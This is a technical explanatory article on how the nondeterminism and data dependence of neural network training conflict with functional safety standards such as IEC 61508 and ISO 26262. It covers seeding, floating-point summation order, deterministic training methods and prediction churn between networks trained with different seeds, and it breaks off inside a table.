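# Why the randomness and data dependence of deep learning conflict with functional safety standards

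## What do functional safety standards ask of software, and how is a neural network made?

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. It covers an airbag, which protects people only if a sensor, a computer and an igniter all work correctly within a fraction of a second, but not a guard rail, which needs no such system. Deep learning is a way of making software in which a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program reproduces a collection of examples, so engineers do not write out the program's behaviour themselves. Makers of cars, trains and satellites want to use deep learning in safety-critical systems, especially to recognise things in camera images, which hand-written programs do badly. But the standards for such systems were developed for hardware and hand-written code, and a deep neural network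 fits them poorly.

The central document is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions. Committees in particular industries base their own standards on it, and it applies directly where an industry has none, as stated in the draft third edition, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The industry versions include ISO 26262 for cars, IEC 61511 for process plants and IEC 62061 for machinery. Railways have EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129, which CENELEC (2001), the European committee for electrical standards, traced to drafts of IEC 61508 or to its principles. Aviation and medicine have their own software standards, DO-178C for airborne software and IEC 62304 for medical device software. *Safe AI* (2022) counts ISO 26262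 and DO-178C among the well-established standards that do not readily carry over to AI.

### Hazards, safety functions and two kinds of failure

IEC 61508 provides the basic definitions, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety systems, repeats them. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the report's Indian edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so some risk always remains.

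A safety function brings about or keeps a safe state to protect against one specific hazardous event. Egawa and Mariani (2022) give the emergency stop as an example in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* adds automatic train stops, anti-lock brakes and the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. Rausand describes the system behind such a function as having sensors, a computer that decides, and a device that acts, such as a valve or a brake. The system must act when the dangerous condition arises and must not act otherwise. The second requirement matters a good deal for a car that can brake by itself on a busy road.

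Failures in protection systems are either random or systematic. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation, as components age or wear out from heat and vibration. Nobody can predict when a given chip will fail, but the failures follow a probability distribution, as *SISSA* (2024), a paper on monitoring vehicle hardware, explains. Engineers can therefore estimate a failure rate. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a design error, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or similar factors will remove it. Texas Instruments' *Types of Faults and Quantitative Random Hardware Failure Metrics* (2020) gives the example of a car whose specification calls for square wheels. According to the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* entry, a systematic failure occurs with probability 1 once its triggering conditions are present.

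All software failures are systematic because software does not wear out, as *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) points out. This is true even of bugs that look random to the user. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) gives the example of a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. A user may see the fault once a month, at unpredictable times, but its cause is in the design, so replacing the computer with a new one of the same type will not fix it.

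### Failure rates for hardware, graded methods for software

The standards grade safety functions by how much care each one needs. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the most demanding. For a function that operates continuously or is needed more than about once a year, each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour. The bands below are from Rausand, and the last column converts the upper limit of each band into running time.

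| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper edge, one failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |

ISO 26262 instead has automotive safety integrity levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the strictest. According to *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a development team determines the level by judging, for each hazard, how often drivers meet the situation, how well a driver could control it and how severe the outcome could be. A function below ASIL A is labelled QM, for quality management, and needs only the company's normal quality process. For example, *Automotive Battery Pack Standards and Design Characteristics* (2025) places a battery fire at ASIL D, overcharging at C and over-discharging at B.

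The car standard states its hardware targets in FIT ("failures in time"), where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the limit for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal as 10 FIT at ASIL D and 100 FIT at ASIL B and C. In the table's units, 10 FIT is 10⁻⁸ per hour, the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. Alongside these limits, Texas Instruments lists two hardware measures that concern the design more than the parts. The first requires that, at ASIL D, at least 99% of the relevant failure rate come from faults that cannot violate the safety goal by themselves or that some mechanism catches. The second, with a threshold of 90% at ASIL D, limits faults that go undetected until another fault occurs. At ASIL B, the two thresholds drop to 90% and 60%.

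These numbers have to be very small because fleets are large. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year accumulate 300 million hours, so a function exactly at the ASIL D limit would still fail about three times a year across the fleet.

The rates apply to hardware, and software has no such targets. The International Electrotechnical Commission explains, in a passage the automation company Omron reproduces in *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, that engineers can generally demonstrate the target figures only for random hardware failures and have to judge the measures against systematic failures qualitatively. "SIL 3 software" means software whose developers used techniques suitable for a SIL 3 safety function, not software that fails less than once in ten million hours. Software faults still add to the real failure rate of the whole function,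 as *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) observes while arguing that learned components should have numerical targets.

For software, the standards list methods instead of setting a rate. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software. They include coding guidelines, design notations, inspections, ways of deriving test cases from requirements, and measures of how much of the code the tests run. Some methods prevent faults, some find faults so that programmers can fix them, and some let the system keep working despite the faults that remain.

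The ASIL determines how strongly the standard recommends each method. Part 6 marks a method as highly recommended, recommended, or neither recommended nor discouraged. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives error handling as an example. For an ASIL C item, the only highly recommended mechanism is graceful degradation, in which a system gives up some functions to keep the essential ones. An ASIL D item would also need independent parallel redundancy. IEC 61508 works in much the same way, with graded software requirements in two annexes to its Part 3, as Omron notes.

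Salay and Czarnecki state the underlying assumption that a sufficiently rigorous development process reduces the residual risk from software failure to an acceptable level. Nobody measures the resulting failure rate and compares it with a limit, so the case for the software's safety depends on whether the methods find and prevent the faults that matter. If a method cannot be applied, or can be applied but no longer finds faults, the case has a gap and there is no measured failure rate to fill it.

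### From a hazard to tested code

Teams use these methods in an order that engineers call the V-model. A team works down the left arm of the V from the hazards, through increasingly detailed requirements and designs, to the code, and then works up the right arm by testing larger and larger pieces.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides an example in SMIRK, an emergency braking system with a camera-based pedestrian detector, developed openly along with its complete safety documentation. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers stress that nobody should ever put it in a real vehicle. When radar detects an object ahead of the car, the software calculates the time to collision, and a neural network uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. If it is a pedestrian, the system brakes at full power.

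The work starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. For SMIRK, the team identified two hazards. The system may miss a pedestrian, which is very severe, although the driver can still brake. It may also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also kill, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. Under ISO 26262, the team then sets a safety goal for each hazard and refines the goals into functional requirements, then technical requirements, and finally hardware and software requirements. SMIRK's top requirement is that the system shall brake "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". The "if" addresses missed pedestrians, and the "only if" addresses ghost braking. One level down, the network must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the time to collision falls below four seconds.

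After the requirements come the software architecture, the design of each unit, and the code. At each step, someone verifies that the new, more detailed description is faithful to the one above it. The team then moves up the other arm, testing single units, then units together, then the whole software against its safety requirements. Finally, the team validates the complete system by checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it.

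This works well for ordinary code, such as a program that calculates time to collision by dividing distance by closing speed. An object 40 metres away that approaches at 15 metres per second will arrive in 2.7 seconds, so the program must pass it on to the pedestrian check. At 5 metres per second it will arrive in 8 seconds, so the program must not pass it on. A tester can work out the right answer before running the test, then check whether the program gives it. If it doesn't, a programmer can find the faulty line, and a reviewer can see which requirement that line was supposed to meet.

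The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Salay and Czarnecki, the safety case lists the hazards and safety goals, follows each requirement from goal to implementation, and includes the results of verification and testing, so that an assessor can trace a piece of software back to the hazard that made it necessary. Later changes to the software must also follow a defined process. The IEC 61508 life cycle, as Rausand describes it, has a modification phase, after which work returns to whichever earlier phase the change affects.

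Functional safety in ISO 26262 concerns malfunctions, and the published scope of the standard's hardware part excludes a system's "nominal performance". A detector that works exactly as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat may not have malfunctioned in this sense. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from such shortcomings of the intended function. With a neural network, malfunctions and shortcomings are hard to tell apart, because there may be no description of correct behaviour for judging whether a given miss is a malfunction.

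### Making the pedestrian detector

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it. The pedestrian detector takes in an image, which to a computer is a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. The first layer of the network multiplies these by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and puts each sum through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with the results of the first, and so on. "Deep" only means that there are many layers. In the simplest case the last layer produces a single number *p* between 0 and 1, which the rest of the system treats as the network's confidence that the image contains a pedestrian. (YOLO, the type of network in SMIRK, also gives the corners of a box around each object it finds.)

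Borg and colleagues' 2018 review mentions networks with hundreds of millions of weights. The code that multiplies and adds is ordinary and short by comparison. A network that recognises pedestrians runs much the same code as one that recognises cats, but with different weights.

Training sets them. Developers collect a training set: images, each with a label that gives the right answer. They start the network with arbitrary weights, run the images through it, and compute a loss, a number that is large when the answers are bad. For an image that does contain a pedestrian a common choice is −ln *p*. If the network gives 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and if it gives 0.1 the loss is 2.3. For an image without a pedestrian the loss is −ln(1 − *p*). Writing *f*(*x*; *w*) for the output of a network with weights *w* on an image *x*, *y* for the label and ℓ for the loss on one image, the loss over a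 training set of *N* images is the average

L(w) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

The computer then works out the gradient of this average, ∇L(w), which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. It moves each weight a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · ∇L(w)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developers choose. This procedure is called gradient descent. In practice, the computer estimates the gradient from a small batch of images at a time and repeats the step many thousands of times until the loss stops falling. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like at any point. Salay and Czarnecki ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and the difficulty of writing one is a large part of why developers turned to learning from examples.

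A low loss on the training images proves little, since a network with enough weights can more or less memorise them. Developers therefore keep back a test set, which the network never sees in training, and measure its errors there. SMIRK's makers divided their images into development data for training, internal test data for checking progress, and verification data that must not have influenced the training in any way. (Machine-learning practitioners often call the middle set the "validation set", which has nothing to do with validation at the top of the V-model.)

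When the developers are satisfied with the network, they freeze it by fixing its weights, which they release as part of the product. Running a trained network on new images is called inference, and it does not change a frozen network. A network could also keep learning in service, but ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that its behaviour would then gradually move away from the behaviour engineers had tested. A frozen network is easier to use for a safety function, but still difficult.

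SMIRK's requirements for its network replace the tester's known answer with target rates. Within 80 metres, the detector must identify pedestrians with an accuracy of 93%. Within 50 metres, it may miss no more than 7% of them. False alarms must not exceed 0.1% per image. Because the car sees the same person in many successive images, another requirement covers runs of five images, or half a second of video. In 99% of these runs, the detector may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. These requirements apply only within a deliberately small operational domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. SMIRK's is limited to a rural road with one lane, clear daylight, a top speed of 70 kilometres per hour, and at most one pedestrian with no other traffic.

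A team can still pass or fail these requirements as a whole, but not on a single case. If the detector misses a person in one test image, it may still meet every accuracy requirement, and there is no faulty line of code to find. The percentages also measure something different from the hardware targets. They measure errors per image in a chosen set of images, while 10 FIT is a rate of failures per hour on the road. Converting one into the other requires assumptions about what the car will encounter and how the errors cluster.

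### The conflict as SAFEXPLAIN stated it

The European Union funded a project on this mismatch, SAFEXPLAIN, which ran from October 2022 to September 2025, according to AIODP's *SAFEXPLAIN* entry. It had case studies in cars, trains and space, and its automotive demonstrator was meant to support assisted braking, according to insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025). The project's summary, in CORDIS's *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*, describes a "fundamental gap" between the need for "deterministic, verifiable and pass/fail test-based software" and deep learning software, which is data-dependent and stochastic, meaning partly random.

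This is a project's description of the problem it sought funding to solve, not a finding. However, the 2018 review by Borg and colleagues, which drew on a series of workshops with Swedish automotive experts, had already concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks).

The statement makes several complaints, and some are stronger than others. "Data-dependent" is the clearest. The weights come from the training images, so a gap in the images can become a gap in the behaviour, and reviewers have no written requirement to check the weights against. "Stochastic" is harder to pin down. It could refer to training, where chance means that a second run on the same images can produce different weights. It could mean that the finished detector might give different answers for the same image at different times. Or it could refer to variation in how long the computer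 takes to process each image. *Safexplain* (Abella, Perez and colleagues, 2023), the project's own paper, proposes configuring the computing platform "to regain determinism" and handling the remaining variation with a probabilistic analysis of timing. A pedestrian detector with frozen weights could have been trained stochastically and still give consistent answers in a consistent time.

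## Where does randomness enter the training of a network?

Randomness enters the training of a network like SMIRK's pedestrian detector at up to five points. Developers add it deliberately at four of them because it improves the finished network or speeds up training. The fifth source is a side effect of the way fast chips add numbers, and it is the hardest to remove.

### Four deliberate sources

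If a network's starting weights were all equal, every sum in a layer would come out the same, every training step would change the weights in the same way, and the layer would never pick out more than one feature of the image. So the computer draws the starting weights at random. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) describes a common choice, a bell curve centred on zero whose width depends on the number of inputs to the layer.

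The next source of randomness is the order of the images, which determines which of them share a mini-batch. The computer shuffles the training set, divides it into mini-batches, and often shuffles again for each epoch (one full pass through the set). With 50,000 images and 512 in a mini-batch, an epoch takes 98 steps.

Many developers also use data augmentation, which means randomly cropping the images slightly or flipping them left to right during training. A mirrored pedestrian is still a pedestrian, so by flipping images developers get more variety without collecting more photographs.

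Some networks also use dropout, which sets a random selection of the network's intermediate values to zero at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them.

With these additions, gradient descent becomes stochastic gradient descent:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (1/|Bₜ|) · Σ ∇ℓ( f(aₜᵢ(xᵢ); wₜ, dₜ), yᵢ ), summed over the images i in Bₜ

Four terms here are random:

- w₀, the starting weights
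- Bₜ, the mini-batch at step t
- aₜᵢ, the alteration of image i at step t
- dₜ, the pattern of values that dropout sets to zero

The learning rate η, the labels yᵢ and the formula f are the same in every run. The fifth source of randomness is the order in which the computer adds the terms of the sum, which can change the result even though it would not in exact arithmetic.

### What a seed controls

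Following Pham and colleagues, *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) separates algorithmic sources of randomness from implementation sources. The four random terms above are algorithmic because they are part of the training method. Implementation sources come from the hardware and software that run the calculation. Pham and colleagues found that these sources alone could change a network's overall accuracy by up to 2.9%.

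Developers can control the algorithmic sources of randomness because the computer's random numbers come from a pseudo-random generator. This is a formula that produces an irregular-looking sequence from a starting number, the seed. Two runs with the same seed draw the same starting weights, mini-batches, flips and dropout patterns.

One program may contain several random number generators. The *Reproducibility* page (2026) in the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, has separate instructions for seeding PyTorch itself, the Python language, the numerical library NumPy, and the helper processes that load data. The sequence a generator produces can also depend on the machine. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics chip and an Apple graphics chip produce three different sequences from the same seed.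 They solved this with a generator that computes the *i*-th random number directly from the seed and *i*, so the sequence stays the same regardless of which chip does the work or how the chip divides it.

A seed can control the deliberate randomness, with some care, but not the randomness that comes from the arithmetic. Summers and Dinneen note that developers cannot seed the randomness in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network operations, and can only switch it on or off.

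### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store weights and gradients as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. Single precision, the common 32-bit format, keeps 24 binary digits, or a little over seven decimal ones. Around 100,000,000 the numbers that the format can represent are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 does not exist and the computer rounds it to 100,000,000. This gives

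(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, rounding removes the 1 before the subtraction. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so the 1 remains. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, which means that grouping the terms differently can change the result.

Small numbers can also produce the effect. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) add 10.02, 0.2 and a number close to 13.1628 in two different orders. The single-precision results differ very slightly but fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so when the computer converts them to a 16-bit format, one becomes 23.375 and the other 23.390625.

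A program that always added its numbers in the same order would make the same rounding errors and get the same result every time. The order varies because training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once. The gradient for a single weight is a long sum over images and positions within each image. In a process called parallel reduction, a GPU divides this sum among many threads, each of which adds up its share, and then combines the partial sums.

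A programmer can make the GPU combine the partial sums in a fixed pattern, for example always in the same pairs. The alternative is atomic addition, an instruction that lets each thread add its partial sum to a shared total as soon as the partial sum is ready. The hardware ensures that no addition gets lost, but the threads add their sums in the order they finish. That order can depend on how long each thread waits for data from memory, among other things, so it can change from one run to the next on the same chip.

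This also happens without a GPU. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, ran the same parallel sum ten times on an ordinary processor and got five different answers, which agreed to fifteen digits. When they fixed the order of the additions, all ten answers were identical.

Automatic kernel selection is another cause. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, and libraries often contain several for the same operation. When the cuDNN library is given a convolution (the basic operation of most image networks) of a new size, an optional feature times the available kernels and uses the fastest from then on. According to PyTorch's documentation, noise in the timing can lead to a different choice on the next run, even on the same machine, and the new kernel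 may add numbers in a different order.

Large training jobs divide sums among GPUs as well as within them, which adds another source of variation. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model twice on two GPUs and got bit-identical results. The results changed when they switched to four GPUs and changed nothing else.

### How one bit changes a whole network

A difference in the fifteenth digit sounds harmless, and in a single calculation it usually is. Training, however, feeds the result of each step into the next, many thousands of times. Write δₜ for the difference between the weights of two runs at step t. While the difference is small and the runs use the same data,

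δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηHₜ) δₜ

where I is the identity matrix and Hₜ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss surface curves. Where the surface curves gently upward, like the inside of a bowl, each step brings the two runs closer together. Where it curves downward, as on a ridge, each step pushes them apart. The same happens where it curves upward so steeply that a step overshoots the bottom. A difference that grew by 10% per step would be about 14,000 times as large after 100 steps and 190 million times as large after 200.

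Summers and Dinneen tested the effect of the smallest possible change to one weight. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with all randomness switched off or fixed. Then they trained it again after changing one weight in the first layer by one unit in its last binary digit, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three (41.27% against 30.85%). By the end of training, both networks had an accuracy of about 90%, but their weights were different. When they used a one-layer network, whose loss surface is a single bowl, runs that started one bit apart stayed close together throughout.

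Summers and Dinneen also trained 100 networks for each source of randomness, varying that source and holding the others fixed. The standard deviation of the accuracy was 0.23 percentage points for starting weights, 0.25 for shuffling, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for cuDNN's arithmetic. When all four varied together, it was 0.26. Any source that changes even one bit sets off the same divergence, so removing three of the four barely reduces the spread. Training remains sensitive after the early epochs. When they kept the runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let them vary, the final spread was almost as large.

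In other experiments, the arithmetic accounted for a smaller share of the variation. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained 50 networks with the same seeds and 50 with different seeds. The spread in accuracy among the same-seed networks was still 74% of the spread among the different-seed networks.

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest comparison between GPUs and CPUs. The researchers fixed the starting weights and generated all the altered images and their order in advance, so every run used the same data in the same sequence. The weights still diverged within 100 steps on GPUs, but they remained identical after 10,000 steps on CPUs. The finished GPU-trained networks gave different predictions for 3.7% of the test images, compared with 7.7% when the starting weights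 also varied.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues repeated the same training run 1,000 times on a GPU. Their network sorted scientific papers into seven subjects using the citations between them, and trained for only ten epochs. The only source of randomness was one operation that used atomic additions. That was enough to give all 1,000 networks different weights, although their final losses were similar. The operation is especially common in networks for graph data, so the experiment doesn't show how fast a camera network would diverge.

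### Making a run repeatable

Hardware randomness, which Bhojanapalli and colleagues called unavoidable, can now be avoided on a single, unchanging setup. PyTorch has a setting that replaces nondeterministic kernels with deterministic ones and stops the program with an error if it reaches an operation that has no deterministic version. Developers can choose a warning instead of an error, but that option is risky for anyone who needs proof of repeatability. According to PyTorch, it lets the fast kernels for attention, the central operation in language models and many newer image networks, keep using nondeterministic code after a single warning.

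The largest example so far is DeepSeek-V4, a family of language models with up to 1.6 trillion weights. Its Chinese developer, DeepSeek (2026), traces randomness in training largely to atomic additions in the backward pass, the part of each step that calculates the gradients. The company's engineers gave each of a GPU's processing blocks its own memory for partial sums, and a further step adds these in a fixed order. They made other operations deterministic in similar ways and report "minimal performance overhead". *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the result as a frontier training system that is deterministic from end to end.

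DeepSeek could do this because it writes its own kernels. Developers who rely on general-purpose software often find it harder. The chipmaker AMD has a training package with a deterministic mode, but that mode does not cover the package's own kernels for DeepSeek-V4. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* reports that two groups of these kernels broke repeatability in tests. The settings that restored it work only on short texts, and AMD calls them "a correctness harness, not a training recipe". AMD recommends deterministic mode for debugging and validation and advises against it for production training.

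The problem of randomness in training is arguably exaggerated. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) cites a method by Chen and colleagues that records the random events of one training run and replays them in the next. Using this method and patches for nondeterministic operations, they reproduced seven networks exactly, one of them commercial. Hatta also cites the US Software Engineering Institute, which regards the irreproducibility of machine learning as largely a myth that careful seeding and control of parallel execution can dispel. The evidence supports that view for one fixed setup.

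A repeatable training run can support a safety argument, because an assessor could rerun it and confirm that the weights in the car came from the declared images and code. DeepSeek values determinism for finding hardware and software faults, because an engineer can replay a run that went wrong.

Fixing the seed makes the choice among possible networks repeatable, but the choice is still arbitrary, because there is no reason to think the resulting network is safer than one trained with another seed. Training also remains sensitive to small changes. Correcting the label on one training image changes the gradient by far more than one bit, so a rerun with the same seed can still produce a different network.

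### Other chips and other versions

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism (the same result every time on the same machine in the same environment) from reproducibility (bit-identical results on different hardware). Deterministic modes provide only determinism. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across its own releases, across platforms, or between CPUs and GPUs, even with identical seeds. AMD says that developers generally also have to keep the number of GPUs and the division of work among them the same. A carmaker repeating a 2026 training run in 2036 might therefore need the original chips and software as well as the original images.

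Srivastava and colleagues trained networks with the same seed, software version and deterministic settings on three types of NVIDIA GPU, and the runs still diverged. One reason is that GPU types differ in the number and size of their computing units, so programs divide the sums differently. The circuits also differ. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that Tensor Cores, the units in NVIDIA chips that multiply matrices, add up their products in ways specific to the hardware. Even a × b + c can vary, because some chips or compilers round only at the end, while others also round after the multiplication.

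Two methods from the autumn of 2026 avoid this problem. Donaghy and colleagues use the same order of addition and the same rounding convention on every type of chip. They trained a language model of about 1.6 billion weights this way, and anyone can recompute a step of its training on a home computer and compare the bits.

Rhyner and colleagues instead avoid rounding, because the order of addition cannot affect a total that is never rounded. They train with 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that a 24-digit total usually holds the exact sum. In one training run, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results were exact. Their program checks each total and uses a slower method to recalculate any that might not be exact. Over 200 training steps, they got identical bits on AMD and NVIDIA chips.

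The cost rises steeply with the amount of variation in equipment that a method has to tolerate:

| What can change without changing the weights | Network | Source | Effect on training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the run | Small image classifier | Summers and Dinneen | About 15% longer |
| Nothing but the run | Small graph network | Shanmugavelu and colleagues | 2.7 times as long |
| Nothing but the run | Language models, with the Megatron Core library | Earlier work cited by Rhyner and colleagues | 2% longer |
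| The number of GPUs, and AMD or NVIDIA chips | Language models | Rhyner and colleagues | 12% to 61% longer on larger inputs |
| NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs or ordinary processors | Language model | Donaghy and colleagues | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |

These figures have different baselines, so only the large differences among them are meaningful. The cross-hardware figures also all come from language models. A pedestrian detector is far smaller and spends most of its time on convolutions, so its overhead could be quite different. Training a detector also costs much less, so a manufacturer might accept a run five times as long, even though the same increase would be far too expensive for a large language model.

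## How differently do networks trained on the same data behave?

Two networks trained on the same images with different seeds usually reach about the same accuracy, but they make many of their mistakes on different images. Suppose two versions of a pedestrian detector each miss one person in a hundred. One may miss crouching people and the other may miss people carrying large boxes, but the test report shows a 99% detection rate for both.

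### Churn and its upper limit

Churn is the share of inputs on which two trained networks give different answers:

Churn(w₁, w₂) = P( ŷ₁ ≠ ŷ₂ )

Here ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the answers that networks with weights w₁ and w₂ give for the same randomly chosen input. Disagreement between the two is called "churn" in industry, according to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), and researchers also use the terms predictive multiplicity and the Rashomon effect. "Churn" sometimes includes disagreements caused by changes in the training data, which *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) treats as a separate problem.

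Accuracy puts a limit on churn. Every image has one right answer, so when two networks disagree about an image, at least one of them is wrong. The number of disagreements therefore cannot exceed the number of mistakes that the two networks make between them. Bhojanapalli and colleagues state this for networks with error rates e₁ and e₂:

Churn ≤ e₁ + e₂

If both networks have the same error rate e, the limit is 2e.

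Two pedestrian detectors that each have an error rate of 1% will each make 10,000 mistakes in a million frames. They can disagree on anywhere from zero frames, if they make exactly the same mistakes, to 20,000, if they never get the same frame wrong. If the only possible answers are pedestrian or no pedestrian, the detectors disagree on a share 2e − 2b of the frames, where e is the error rate of each detector and b is the share of frames that both get wrong. Testing one detector is enough to measure e, but measuring b requires training and testing a second one.

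### Measured spread and measured churn

Coakley and Gundersen made the broadest measurements of accuracy. They ran 186 experiments, each with 100 training runs that differed only in the seed. They used deterministic settings, so the arithmetic added nothing to the spread. Twenty-eight of the experiments were on image classification, and the other 158 were on forecasting things such as road traffic and weather.

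In the image experiments, the gap between the best and worst of 100 networks ranged from 0.9 to 9.0 percentage points and was widest for a 101-layer network that classified photographs of flowers. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 1.2 points for a 20-layer network and 3.2 points for a 56-layer network of the same family. The 56-layer network's gap was 6.6 points on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Longer training reduced the 20-layer network's gap from 11.0 points after 10 epochs to 1.2 after 200. Neither the size of an image network nor its average accuracy reliably predicted how much its results would vary. About 1% of the image runs were unusually poor outliers, compared with almost 3% of the forecasting runs.

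A developer can spot a poor run in the test results and train again. Churn is harder to notice because it can be large even when accuracy hardly varies. The accuracies of Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 networks had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points, but pairs of these networks disagreed on about 10.7% of the test images. Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured churn over ten runs on each of five image collections:

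| Images | Error rate | Upper limit on churn | Measured churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 12.8% | 25.7% | 14.3% |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 24.0% | 48.0% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.7% | 53.5% | 26.8% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 39.0% | 78.1% | 27.0% |

Most of this churn comes from images that are hard for every network, but a second network also misclassified 5.9% of the ImageNet images and 2.6% of the CIFAR-10 images that the first classified correctly. So a detector may fail a test case that another detector from the same training process passed.

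Bhojanapalli and colleagues also checked whether the disagreements were mostly near-ties, in which a tiny change in confidence changes the answer. They found that the networks' confidence values differed substantially from run to run. They reduced churn from 15.2% to 11.5% on ImageNet and from 5.7% to 4.3% on CIFAR-10 by training two networks side by side, penalising them for disagreeing, and keeping one. This doubled the computation needed for training.

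### The argument that these differences are harmless

Measured churn is close to the error rate for the three collections of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN). Jordan (2023) proves why this happens in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, simplifying earlier work by Jiang and colleagues. The proof assumes that networks trained in the same way are calibrated as a group. For example, among the images that 30% of the networks label as cats, 30% really are cats. If this holds for every class and every percentage, expected churn equals the error rate exactly. Churn on ImageNet and iNaturalist is well below the error rate, so the assumption is only approximate. If churn equaled the error rate for the detector with 1% error, two networks would disagree on 10,000 of a million frames. Each would make 5,000 mistakes that the other also makes and 5,000 of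 its own.

Jordan claims that networks trained with different seeds are nearly all equally good, even though they differ on individual images. Jordan trained a 9-layer network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

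Jordan explains this by treating each test image as a biased coin. One image in the test set was right in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. If the two outcomes had nothing to do with each other, both would be right in 21.97% of runs, and the measured figure was 21.83%. A network's score is then the result of 10,000 separate coin flips, and some networks get more heads than others by luck. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong and n is the number of test images, the variance of the score is

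(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, nearly all of the measured 0.149. From the remainder, Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

The formula can also be used to check other experiments. For a given average error rate e, the sum is largest when all images are equally hard, so luck alone cannot produce a standard deviation above √(e(1 − e)/n). The table compares some of Coakley and Gundersen's results with this limit.

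| Network and images | Mean accuracy | Measured standard deviation (points) | Most that luck could produce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers, CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 110 layers, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 56 layers, CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| 56 layers, CIFAR-100 | 67.9% | 1.41 | 0.47 |
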